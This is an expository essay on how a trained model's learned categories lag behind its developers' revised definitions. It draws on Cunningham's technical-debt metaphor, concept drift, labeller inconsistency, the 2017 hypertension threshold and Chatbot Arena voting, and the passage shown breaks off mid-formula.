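# When a trained model's concepts lag behind its developers' revised understanding of the task

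## Technical debt and how a trained model comes to owe it

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to explain why his team kept rewriting a program that already worked. In his sense, technical debt is the future work and friction that developers take on by shipping software that doesn't reflect what they later come to understand about it.

Machine-learning models can fall into the same condition. Developers train a model on examples that people have sorted into categories, and the finished model sorts new cases in much the same way. As people learn more about the task, they may conclude that they drew a category's boundary in the wrong place, but that conclusion doesn't change the model.

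### How a model gets its categories

Most current models are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and these weights hold what the model has learned. To train a network, developers give it examples, each with a label, the answer that a person has chosen as correct. Where the network's answer differs from the label, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this across all the examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field with over 100 expert contributors, explains that the training process discovers patterns, called features, in the data. The network ends up using these features rather than patterns written by programmers.

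Suppose a company runs a discussion site and wants a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, to flag abusive messages. The team writes a guideline that defines abuse as threats, slurs and insults aimed at a person. Labellers read 100,000 old messages, each with its surrounding thread, and mark each message as abusive or acceptable. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until it reproduces most of the labellers' answers, and the company starts using it.

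A year later the moderators notice a pattern that the guideline missed. About thirty users will pick one member and answer everything she posts with mild jokes, quoting her own phrases back at her. No single message contains an insult, but the targeted members leave the site. The team decides that coordinated mockery counts as abuse. The classifier still lets it through because the 100,000 training messages included such mockery, and the labellers, correctly following the guideline, marked it acceptable. Training therefore pushed the weights towards passing it.

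The team's intended concept (the rule the developers would use at a given date to sort cases) has now changed, but the learned concept (the rule the trained model applies, as seen in its outputs) has not changed since training.

Large language models, which produce text, go through more stages of training. In pretraining, developers train a network on a very large body of text for weeks or months, which gives it broad information about language and the world. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of new examples. In training from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and the training procedure rewards the kinds they favour. Nobody has to label anything "abusive" at this last stage. If the raters reliably mark down cruel jokes but accept gentle ridicule, the model can still learn to distinguish the two.

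After release, a model's weights stay the same until the developer trains it again. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, describe AI agents as relying on models whose weights are fixed at deployment and change rarely, if at all, during the system's lifetime. Their company makes an external memory system for such agents, so they have an interest in this claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a less static picture, in which developers often keep large models current by repeatedly fine-tuning them and connecting them to databases of recent facts. But developers must decide to do these things, and a moderator's change of mind does not by itself alter the weights.

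### Cunningham's metaphor and its two readings

The debt metaphor came from work on WyCASH+, a program that Wyatt Software built for managers of short-term securities. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) describes a market where issuers and buyers negotiated the securities between themselves and new types appeared often. The team began with a working prototype, extended it in small steps, and rewrote the mature sections many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham wrote. A little debt sped up development if the team promptly repaid it with a rewrite. Every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counted as interest, and an organisation that never repaid its debt could come to a standstill.

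In a video recorded in 2009 and transcribed as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham recalls telling his boss that if the program did not match what the team now understood to be the proper way to think about its financial objects, the programmers would keep stumbling over the disagreement, and the lost time would be like interest on a loan. He had not explained in 1992 what made first-time code not quite right, and many readers supposed that the fault was haste. He corrected them in the video, saying that he favoured code that reflected the team's current understanding, even when that understanding was partial, and that he was never in favour of writing code poorly.

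The 1992 text supports Cunningham's recollection, which is not the best evidence of what he originally meant because it came 17 years later. In that text, he called the repeated revision of mature sections "key to understanding", and he used the metaphor to describe the pitfall of failing to consolidate the code. In his own annotated list of publications, *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*, he also describes the report as introducing the debt metaphor "for code consolidation".

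The careless-code reading became the usual one anyway. In *Technical Debt*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2019) presents the metaphor as a way of thinking about how to deal with "cruft", deficiencies in internal quality that make a system harder to modify than it ideally would be. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, writes of messy code that accumulates when teams put speed ahead of quality. Her "cognitive debt" is the reverse of Cunningham's case, because the team's understanding falls behind the code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (November 2026) still described Cunningham's term as a trade of long-term quality for short-term efficiency. Practitioners do not agree on a meaning. In the 2025 survey of 593 people behind Forrester's *What Technical Debt Means To IT Professionals*, only 27% chose "immature" code.

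Technical debt researchers have a stricter definition, which is awkward to apply to a model's categories. In *Reframing Technical Debt*, a manifesto from a research workshop, Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues (2025) define debt as design or implementation constructs that are "expedient in the short term" but can make future changes harder or impossible. They limit its impact to internal qualities, chiefly how easily developers can maintain and extend the system, and they caution against calling every problem in a project debt. When a classifier lets mockery through, users can see the failure, so under the workshop's definition the bad verdicts would not themselves be debt. Only the difficulty of changing them would qualify. Cunningham's definition carries over better to trained models because it starts a step earlier, with the mismatch between the program and its makers' understanding.

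Fowler (2009), in *Technical Debt Quadrant*, allowed for both readings by sorting debts by whether the team was reckless or prudent and whether it took them on deliberately or inadvertently. His example of a prudent, inadvertent debt came from a colleague whose project had clean code and a happy client, but whose team now realised what the design should have been. Fowler thought this inevitable even for excellent designers, and identified it as the kind of debt Cunningham had meant in the video. Plant, in the blog post *Knowledge creates technical debt*, concludes that a debt can therefore appear at any time, apparently from nowhere, when someone learns something. The abuse team is in this position. Its guideline was sensible and its labels were accurate, but it incurred a debt at the meeting where it changed its mind.

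### The metaphor in machine learning

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the technical debt metaphor to machine learning. They argued that teams can develop and deploy a learning system fairly quickly and cheaply but find it difficult and expensive to maintain, because it has all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and others of its own. Programmers normally divide software into parts with firm boundaries, so that they can alter one part without disturbing the rest. Data weakens those boundaries because it influences how the system behaves. The researchers saw little prospect of restoring them by specifying the intended behaviour more tightly, since developers use machine learning precisely where they cannot express the behaviour they want in code alone. For example, a list of forbidden words catches only some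 abuse.

They described several sources of debt, including entanglement, in which a change to one input alters the effect of the others; feedback loops, in which a model influences its own future training data; and undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's outputs without its owners' knowledge. Their evidence was their own experience of live systems at Google. They reported no experiment and did not measure the costs, so the paper is best taken as informed testimony about how these systems go wrong. Bogner and colleagues have since added data, model, configuration and ethics debt to the list, according to *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a literature review.

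Sculley and colleagues treated debt as the long-term cost of moving quickly, which is closer to the popular reading than to Cunningham's. They discussed changes in the external world at some length, but had no separate heading for a team that revises its own idea of the category. The closest case they discussed was a team that has a model for one problem and needs a solution to "a slightly different problem". The abuse team could meet its new need by training a small second model that takes the classifier's score and corrects it for mockery. That would be quick, but it would make the second model dependent on the first, so the team would have to check how any improvement to the classifier affected the correction before judging it.

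### Borrowing, interest and repayment in a neural network

Cunningham's metaphor has three parts, and they do not fit a neural network equally well.

The comparison to borrowing fits, with one reservation. Cunningham thought it was a good idea to rush software out the door to get some experience with it. The abuse team did the same with its definition. Members got a year of protection from threats and slurs, and the team learned about mockery from live cases. If it had waited for a complete definition, it might never have seen the cases it needed. The reservation comes from Fowler, who could think of no financial parallel to a prudent debt taken on inadvertently. A borrower knows the sum on the day of the loan, whereas the abuse team could have guessed that its guideline was incomplete but not where the gaps were.

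Fowler illustrates the interest on technical debt with a feature that would take four days to add to a well-organised program but takes six in a confusing one. The interest is the extra two days. Cleaning up the program would take five days, so adding one feature would take nine days with the clean-up and six without it. Adding three such features would take 17 days with the clean-up and 18 without it. Fowler also notes that the metaphor is imperfect. A bank charges interest for the passage of time, but interest on code is due only when somebody has to work on that code, so bad code that nobody needs to touch can stay as it is.

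A classifier with an outdated category incurs some interest of Fowler's kind, for instance when engineers have to build each new moderation tool around its blind spot. It incurs another kind whenever it runs, because every mocking thread it passes is a new error, even if no engineer has opened the project that month. Much of the harm falls on the site's members, who did not take on the debt. Because this interest accrues even when nobody works on the system, the model resembles a bank loan more closely than code does. The system has no stable part that the team can safely leave alone, unless mockery stops or the site closes. We cannot tell from the metaphor whether the interest also grows over time, as Cunningham believed it did for neglected programs.

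The debt metaphor fits worst when it comes to repayment. Cunningham's method was refactoring, the reorganisation of existing code, which he said required code clean enough for a programmer to see what its writers had been thinking. In 1992 he also credited the modular style of the WyCASH+ code with keeping rewrites manageable. If the discussion site used hand-written moderation software, a programmer could find the function that defined abuse, read it and add a clause. The classifier's definition is spread across weights that nobody wrote or can edit line by line, and an adjustment that catches mockery may disturb how it classifies sarcasm or friendly teasing.

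Cunningham also said that the WyCash team modified its program "to look as if we had known what we were doing all along", which suggests another way repayment could be understood. By this standard, the team has repaid its debt when the classifier sorts messages as it would have if the labellers had used the present guideline from the start. The practical route is to relabel the examples and then either fine-tune the existing model or train a new one from scratch, starting with random weights. Both require much more than computing time; Tablan and colleagues mention a fresh cycle of evaluation and safety checks for every update. Good refactoring makes a program easier to revise next time, but retraining a model produces weights that are no more legible than the old ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) formalises a sequence of updates in which each applies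 to weights that earlier updates have already changed.

Cunningham's condition still applies, but now to the training data and the records around it. Sculley and colleagues reasoned that if data replaces code in these systems, and code needs tests, then data needs tests too. By the same reasoning, data needs to be readable. If the abuse team kept its old guideline, the surrounding threads and the labellers' notes on doubtful cases, it can find the threads where someone remarked on ridicule and relabel those. If it kept only messages and verdicts, it may have to reread all 100,000. Storey observes that teams best capture the reasons for a decision when they make it, and that recovering them later can be difficult and sometimes impossible. Less can be corrected this way in a large language model, because part of what it has learned about mockery comes from pretraining text that nobody labelled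 for the purpose.

None of this measures the debt. Sculley and colleagues concede that the metaphor does not provide "a strict metric that can be tracked over time", and they warn that a team's continued speed is not evidence of low debt, because the full effects appear only later. They suggest questions instead, such as how precisely a team can measure the impact of a change and whether improving one model degrades others. Fowler likewise considers estimates for ordinary software, including his own four and six days, to have "pretty low" accuracy. The abuse team can at least sort a sample of messages under the old guideline and again under the new one, then count how many are classified differently. That count would not measure the debt, since one misjudged thread may drive a member off the site while another may bother nobody.

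## What the lag is, and how it differs from drift, noise and error

The share of messages that the abuse team's old and new guidelines classify differently is the lag. To define it exactly, let c0 be the intended concept when the team trained the classifier, c1 the intended concept now, and f the rule that the classifier in fact applies. Give all three the same messages, and write P for the proportion of messages on which something holds. Then:

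- E0 = P(f ≠ c0) is the classifier's error rate by the old guideline.
- L = P(c0 ≠ c1) is the lag.
- E1 = P(f ≠ c1) is the classifier's error rate by the present guideline.

The classifier does not appear in the definition of L, which compares two versions of the developers' own rule.

### How the lag turns into error

With two possible labels, "abusive" and "acceptable", E0 and L nearly fix E1. If the classifier agreed with the old guideline about a message and the guideline's answer has not changed, the classifier is right today. If it agreed and the answer has changed, it is wrong today, and it is also wrong if it disagreed and the answer has stayed the same. If it disagreed and the answer has since changed, it is right, because with only two labels the new answer must be the one it gave. Today's errors are therefore the messages with exactly one of the two disagreements. Adding E0 to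 L counts the messages with both disagreements twice, when they should not count at all, so we subtract them twice:

E1 = E0 + L − 2P(f ≠ c0 and c0 ≠ c1)

Suppose the team samples 10,000 messages. The classifier's label differs from the old guideline's on 400 of them (E0 = 4%), the two guidelines give different labels on 600 (L = 6%), and 50 messages are in both groups (0.5%). Under the new guideline, 350 of the old errors are still errors and there are 550 new ones, for a total of 900. The measured error has risen from 4% to 9%, although the model has not changed.

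The overlap could have been anywhere from zero to 400 messages, so E1 could have been anywhere from 10% down to 2%. The overlap helps less with three or more labels, because a classifier that didn't give the old answer may have given a third answer that is wrong under both guidelines.

Once the guideline has changed, fitting the classifier more closely to the old one has limited value. If E0 fell to zero, E1 would still be 6%. If engineers removed only the 50 overlapping "errors", E0 would improve to 3.5% and E1 would worsen to 9.5%. Similarly, Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, saw little point in fitting a model closely to a definition that may change before anyone uses the model. In consumer credit, for example, lenders often define default as falling three months behind with repayments, but might later prefer four.

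### Measuring it

L is a proportion of a particular set of cases. On a gardening forum where nobody mocks anyone, the same two guidelines might give identical verdicts on every message. The team therefore has to say which messages it sampled and compare verdicts message by message.

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison using a revision that researchers had actually adopted. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which collects records of protests in the United States, included labour strikes in the 2021 edition of its labelling rules and excluded them in the 2024 edition. Three language models labelled the same 3,249 texts under each edition. Switching editions changed 9.7% of Gemma 4 31B's labels, 13.0% of Qwen 3.6 27B's and 20.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's.

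Part of that is noise. When the researchers reworded two other protest definitions without changing their rules, the same three models changed 5.6%, 8.7% and 12.0% of their labels. Neither definition was the Consortium's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests wording alone could account for more than half of the apparent lag. The researchers also chose texts that included many borderline cases, which raises the figure above what ordinary news would give. The abuse team can estimate its own noise by having labellers apply the old guideline twice to the same sample.

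Comparing totals would have hidden most of the change. Under the 2024 edition, Claude Sonnet 5 counted 70.3% of the texts as protests, down only 1.7 percentage points. It dropped about 300 texts from the category but offset most of that loss by adding texts it had previously marked "indeterminate".

L also requires that the old guideline covered the case. The abuse guideline covered mockery, which it treated as acceptable. If the guideline covered only words and members start posting doctored photographs of each other, the team's first ruling on photographs fills a gap, and there is no verdict under c0 to compare.

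### Concept drift and concept evolution

Concept drift is a change in the world that alters the data or how inputs relate to the right output. Suppose members of the site start calling each other "teapot" as an insult. The guideline still defines insults aimed at a person as abuse, and nobody on the team has changed their mind. But a message that used to be harmless is now abusive, and the classifier still allows it.

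In their 1990s paper *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat traced drift to conditions that affect the right answer but that the learning program can't observe. For example, "mild weather" means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa. They reported that theorists measured how large a drift was by the probability that two successive concepts disagree on a randomly drawn example. L is the same probability, so the size of a change does not reveal its cause.

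Nor does the standard formal definition. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, say that drift has occurred between times t0 and t1 if, for some input X,

p_t0(X, y) ≠ p_t1(X, y)

where y is the correct output and p is the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. They call it real drift when p(y|X), the chance of each output given the input, has changed. They call it virtual drift when only p(X), the mix of inputs, has changed. The new meaning of "teapot" is real drift. A new football section that brings in a flood of friendly boasting would be virtual drift.

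By the formula, the team's decision about mockery is also real drift, because it changes p(y|X): the same thread now has a different correct label. The survey's example is a reader of property news who buys a house and starts looking for a holiday destination, so the same articles about houses are no longer relevant. Hand likewise noted that researchers sometimes use "concept drift" for changed definitions. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) gave the change in a person's own idea of a category a separate name, concept evolution, which fits the mockery case.

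The team can tell lag from drift by relabelling last winter's messages, judging each as members would have understood it at the time. Its verdicts on mockery will change, but its verdicts on "teapot" will stay the same because the word was harmless then.

Lag and drift need different repairs. Widmer and Kubat's programs kept a moving window of recent examples and discarded older ones, which makes sense if the old examples describe conditions that no longer hold. The abuse team's old threads are still typical of the site and only their labels are out of date, so discarding them would waste useful examples.

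The distinction also matters for detection. The adaptive systems that Gama and colleagues describe make a prediction, wait for the true label, and adjust the model if the error has grown. This works for a loan model like the one Hand studied, using records of 92,258 customers of a British bank. Its coefficients never changed, and its error rate rose between 1993 and 1997 as the customers changed. The method would not work for mockery as long as the "true" labels came from the old guideline, because the error the team measured would stay at 4%.

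### Noise, ordinary error and the wrong rule

If a tired labeller marks "I know where you live, watch out" as acceptable, that is label noise, because the message was already abusive under the guideline and the labeller misapplied it. With enough further labels, correct ones will usually outnumber such mistakes. More labels would not change the result for mockery, because the labellers agreed on it.

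Hand worked out what noise does when labellers confuse two classes equally often in both directions. If r is the true odds that a message is abusive and δ is the share of labels wrongly switched, the odds in the data become

r* = (r + ε) / (εr + 1), where ε = δ / (1 − δ)

If 10% of labels are switched at random, true odds of 3 to 1 that a message breaks the rules appear as about 2.3 to 1. This noise moves the odds towards even but never past it, so the best place to draw the line doesn't change if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. But if the team removes messages only at odds above 2.5 to 1, the noise would make it leave this message up. A revision, by contrast, is meant to move the line even when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

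Ordinary error occurs when the guideline and labels are right but the classifier still gets a message wrong, for instance by flagging "idiot" but missing "id1ot". Such errors belong to E0.

A model can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels. Suppose most of the abuse in the training messages came from the site's politics section. The classifier could learn partly to flag politics, and it would score well on a test drawn from the same messages. But it would flag a calm thread about tax and miss an insult in a gardening thread. These mistakes are also part of E0, although a test sample with few calm political threads would underestimate them. The classifier never learned c0, and relabelling the old messages under the new guideline would leave the link between politics and abuse in place.

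### The forms a revision can take

Some revisions leave the classifier's old outputs usable, and others call for information that those outputs do not contain.

| Revision | Case from the discussion site | Are the old outputs enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | "Abusive" becomes "harmful", with the same rule | Yes |
| Merging | "Threat" and "insult" become one category | Yes |
| Splitting | "Abusive" becomes "threat", "slur" and "insult" | No; someone must look at the messages again |
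| Moving a boundary | The mildest insults no longer count | Only if the classifier also gave a severity score |
| Adding a dimension | The verdict now depends on how many members target the same person | No; the team needs the pattern of posts |
| Rejecting the old question | "Is this message abusive?" gives way to "Are others driving this member away?" | No; the unit is now a person |

Old outputs are enough when a fixed rule g turns every old answer into the right new one, so that c1 = g(c0). The team can then apply g to the classifier's outputs. The results will be correct wherever the classifier matched c0, so their error cannot exceed E0. A pure renaming should therefore count as no lag, and the team has to translate the names before computing L.

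Biology has examples of both kinds. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested how well models can name organisms from images, and measured what it called "taxonomic revision lag" as the gap between a lenient and a strict scoring of the same answers. One revision changed the phylum of plants from Magnoliophyta to Tracheophyta, and a lookup table can convert the old answer to the new one. But the reference taxonomy had split the class Reptilia into four classes, so a lookup table can't convert the answer "Reptilia" for a snake into a single class. The gap was 0.100 for reptiles, three times the next-largest gap.

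Splitting a category does less damage if the developers kept what they need to relabel the old data or to trace new categories back to old ones. In *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical papers on prion disease, annotators first labelled terms such as "FLAIR" and "T1-weighted" as imaging tests and later moved them to a new label for imaging sequences. Anyone with the text and a list of those terms could make the same change automatically. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends numbering each version of a set of categories and recording which earlier category each new one came from. Analysts can then count old and new records together under the original category, though they still can't sort the old records into the new subcategories this way.

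Real revisions often combine several forms. *CLEO* (Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues, 2024) describes how Mapillary Vistas, a collection of labelled street images, grew from 66 classes to 124. The revision split "billboard" into several kinds of sign and added "traffic island" for parts of the images that had been unlabelled.

When a revised definition adds a dimension, even rereading every text may not settle how to label it, because the text may not contain the necessary information. Retraining the model can't recover that information either. For example, one protest definition that Mamaev and colleagues used required at least three participants and another required at least 50, but news reports often omit the size of the crowd. Across five protest definitions, the models marked between 8.6% and 63.2% of the texts "indeterminate".

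### The hypertension threshold

In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for hypertension, or high blood pressure, from 140/90 to 130/80 millimetres of mercury. A patient qualifies if either the pressure as the heart beats (the first number) or the pressure between beats (the second) reaches the threshold. Among US adults surveyed from 2011 to 2014, 31.9% had hypertension by the older guideline and 45.6% by the new one. Both figures come from the same measurements, so the difference is due to the change in definition.

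Everyone over the old line is also over the new one, so all the changed labels go in one direction and the difference in prevalence here equals L, at 13.7% of adults. A model that reproduced the old definition perfectly would have an E0 of zero and an E1 of 13.7%. It would miss three in ten of the people who meet the new definition.

The same revision produces a different lag elsewhere. *Insight into blood pressure targets for universal coverage of hypertension services*, a study of 27,165 Iranians aged 25 and over, reports that the revision raised the prevalence of hypertension from 29.9% to 53.7%, a lag of 23.8 percentage points. Among those aged 25 to 34, prevalence rose from 7.3% to 30.7%. *Prevalence, awareness, treatment, and control of hypertension*, a study of Iranians aged 35 to 70, reports a rise from 22.3% to 36.5%, and the newly labelled were mainly young, literate men with few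 other risk factors. An outdated model can therefore be wrong about some groups far more often than its average error rate suggests.

Hand wrote that a class can be redefined in retrospect only if someone kept the raw measurements, and he observed that often nobody has. Clinics do record blood pressure, but the numbers alone may not be enough to relabel old cases under the moved boundary. The trials behind the lower targets used a careful procedure, taking several readings from a seated, resting patient. Ebell and Slawson (2025) write in *BP Target Should Be a Shared Decision That Balances Benefits and Harms* that a reading of 140/90 in a typical clinic may be 130/80 under that procedure. A developer would therefore also need to know how the nurse took each reading.

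The date of the training data does not reliably show which definition a model learned. *Prevalence of Self-Reported Hypertension and Antihypertensive Medication Use Among Adults*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that about 30% of adults reported a diagnosis of hypertension throughout 2017–2021. Many people with hypertension are never diagnosed, so this figure does not directly show which threshold doctors used. But a model trained on diagnoses from 2021 could easily have learned a threshold closer to the old one than to the official one.

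### Hidden distinctions and lucky mistakes

A model might estimate a patient's blood pressure from other health records, compare the estimate with 140/90, and output only "hypertension" or "no hypertension". Internally, it already separates people at 135 from people at 115, but it outputs "no hypertension" for both. The learned concept is the rule seen in a model's outputs, so this model lags as much as one that never estimated blood pressure.

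The patient at 135 gets the same wrong answer with or without the internal estimate, but the estimate probably affects how much work the repair takes. If a programmer wrote the final comparison by hand, the repair takes two new numbers. A neural network has no such line of code to edit. The size of a lag and the work needed to repair it are separate quantities, and a large lag can be easy to remove.

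The classifier flagged the 50 overlapping messages in the abuse team's sample contrary to the old guideline, and the team now agrees that they were abusive. This agreement alone doesn't show that the classifier understood mockery before its developers did.

The numbers only weakly support that idea. If old errors and revised cases were unrelated, about 24 messages in 10,000 would fall in both groups (4% of 6%), and 50 did. But classifier mistakes and guideline revisions both tend to involve borderline messages, so some excess is likely anyway. The classifier may have flagged a thread because a quoted phrase contained a swear word. To find out, the team could compare how often the classifier flagged mockery with how often it flagged friendly teasing in similar language. The classifier also passed the other 550 of the 600 messages the team reclassified. E1 rightly counts the 50 verdicts as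 correct, whatever the reason for them.

### Better understanding or a change of policy

The formula for L does not require c1 to be better than c0. In the protest rules, for example, neither edition's definition of a strike is wrong. Mamaev and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers who replace one set of labels with another tend to call the new set an improvement, but argue that the correct definition depends on what the researcher wants to estimate.

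A revision reflects better understanding if the people who held the old rule would give it up on learning the new facts, with their aims unchanged. The decision about mockery passes this test because the team had always wanted to stop members from driving each other off the site, and it learned that mockery does this. If a new owner bans swearing to make the site suitable for families, that revision fails the test. Nobody has learned anything new about swearing, and the old rule served the old aim well.

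The new hypertension threshold rests on both evidence and judgement. LeFevre (2018), in *ACC/AHA Hypertension Guideline*, reviewed the nine trials behind it, which had enrolled people at high risk of cardiovascular disease. Lower blood pressure targets reduced major cardiovascular events from 7.3% to 6.2% of participants and strokes from 2.9% to 2.4%, with no statistically significant reduction in deaths. Extending the label beyond high-risk patients to everyone above 130/80 also required a judgement about how much unnecessary treatment to accept. LeFevre, who had sat on the panel behind a rival 2014 guideline, called the extension "an overreach". The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the guideline, objecting that it made over 100 recommendations but rested on a systematic review of only four questions.

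Experts still draw the line in different places. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) recommended lower treatment targets for most patients and said that risk rises continuously with blood pressure. It nevertheless kept 140/90 as the definition of hypertension and added an "elevated" category below it. *New BP guideline* (Berg, 2025) reports that the 2025 US guideline kept the 2017 categories. Both bodies favour lower pressures but disagree about the label, so the choice of label is at least partly policy. The 2017 guideline also changed the label much more than the treatment. The share of US adults classed as having hypertension rose by 13.7 percentage points, while the share recommended medication rose by only 1.9 points.

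Both kinds of revision create lag, and both can require the same relabelling and retraining. Only better understanding creates technical debt in Cunningham's sense, because the software then reflects less than its makers know. The ban on swearing is closer to a customer's request for a new feature. After learning about mockery, the abuse team has reason to reopen the complaints it dismissed last year, and little reason to keep the old rule. After the ban on swearing, last year's decisions are still correct under last year's policy, and the team has reason to keep the old labels in case the next owner reverses the ban. If 450 of the 600 changed verdicts in the team's sample concerned mockery and 150 concerned swearing, the lag would be 6%, and 4.5 percentage points of it would come from debt.

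## How developers' and raters' standards change

The abuse team changed its guideline at a meeting, so it knows when the change happened and what the old rule was. Many changes in people's standards go unrecorded. A labeller may sort the same message differently in March and in May without noticing, and a developer may not know what makes an answer bad until she has read several bad ones. Researchers have measured such changes by giving people the same material twice and by tracking how the public judged unchanged models over time.

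### Labelling the same pages twice

Kulesza and colleagues, who named concept evolution, tested how common it was among machine-learning experts. Nine experts labelled the same 200 web pages in two sessions four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37 labels. Amershi (2016), a co-author, reported the result in a talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*.

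Experts who were merely careless would move about as many pages into a category as out of it. For six of the nine experts, significantly more changes went in one direction than the other, which suggests that they had moved the category's boundary. The test doesn't show whether the second boundary was better than the first.

Kulesza and colleagues proposed a remedy called structured labelling. In an ordinary labelling tool, the labeller puts each item in a fixed bin, such as "cat" or "not cat". A structured tool also lets her make named groups inside each bin. If she isn't sure whether a poster of a cat counts, she can start a group called "cat poster" and add later posters to it. If she then decides that posters don't count, she can move the whole group to the other bin. An assisted version of the tool recommends a group for each new item and shows her similar items. In the experiments, people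 revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with ordinary labelling. These results are compatible because a labeller who can find all the similar items can change them together.

If labellers had put these threads in a group called "many users teasing one member", the abuse team would have avoided much of its relabelling. But a labeller would have had to notice at the time that the threads were a doubtful case.

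Crowdworkers were less consistent than the nine experts. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Hovy and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The crowdworkers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and each other's labels 66.7% of the time. On offensive language, the task closest to the abuse team's, the figures were 74.4% and 68.3%. The researchers had chosen texts that earlier labellers disagreed about, so ordinary texts would probably give higher figures. In an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, they found only 56 that reported how well labellers agreed with themselves.

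Consistency seems to depend heavily on how precisely the labels are defined. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The functions had names but no written definitions. The expert repeated the task at intervals of five weeks to ten months, and Shvets measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.47 to 0.73 on where segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 on which function they had. The expert had invented the functions, so unfamiliarity can't explain the low agreement on them.

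At the other extreme, the sole annotator in *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a project on medieval Latin documents, chose the same part of speech for recurring phrases 99.3% of the time, weeks or months apart. Grammar has explicit rules, and stock phrases are the easiest material to label consistently. Each study followed only one person, but raters' consistency in applying the label "abusive" probably falls somewhere between the two results.

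A labeller's inconsistency over time can make it hard to measure lag, the share of cases on which the old and new rules disagree. The abuse team put its lag at 6%. If one labeller as consistent as Kulesza's experts had applied the old guideline in January and the new one in February, about a fifth of the labels might have changed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the guideline.

### Criteria that developers find by grading

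Developers who build products on language models often write a list of criteria and have a program check each output against it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that suggests criteria and writes several possible tests for each. The tool asks the developer to mark a sample of outputs as good or bad, then keeps the tests that best match those grades. Nine practitioners each tried it for up to 40 minutes, on a task in which a model read tweets and listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each.

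The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked them out by grading. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Some participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass lists made up mostly of proper nouns. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," had to rethink what the hashtag rule was for after noticing that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike".

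One participant mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, because they wanted to match their earlier grades. A model trained on those grades would learn a standard the grader had already abandoned.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled even after an hour or two of grading. The participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, so a new model with different faults would give them reason to adapt again. The researchers compare this to courts, where judges keep refining a standard as new cases arrive. The study did not test this argument, since nobody graded for long enough. It is more convincing for the abuse team, which keeps encountering new kinds of abuse, than for someone labelling Latin nouns.

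In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for judging answers from the prompt alone, then revise them after reading three models' answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before reading the answers, and an average of 4.2 afterwards. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them.

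But people also began to require features that the answers happened to have, such as bulleted lists. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether some criteria drift is overfitting, meaning that people draw a general rule from incidental features of a few examples. A dietitian who bans a harmful diet has learned that models recommend it, but one who asks for bullet points after reading a bulleted answer may have found them clearer or may just have got used to them.

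### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed language models. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

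For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs received enough votes in both years to compare directly. The share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rise might have come from visitors asking harder questions, but it was still 1.57 points a month when the researchers controlled for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts, and 1.30 on easy English prompts. Their records don't include the prompts, so they can't exclude a subtler change in the questions. The rise also continued during the periods between changes to the website.

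Another possibility is that fussier people joined the site. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared each voter's earlier and later votes. Among 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair at least a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month, though this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes. The site identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people in one office. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month. This was already true of their first recorded vote, so fatigue from voting is very unlikely to explain it.

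Chen and colleagues explain the votes with a simple model. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and r the lowest quality that the voter will accept. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

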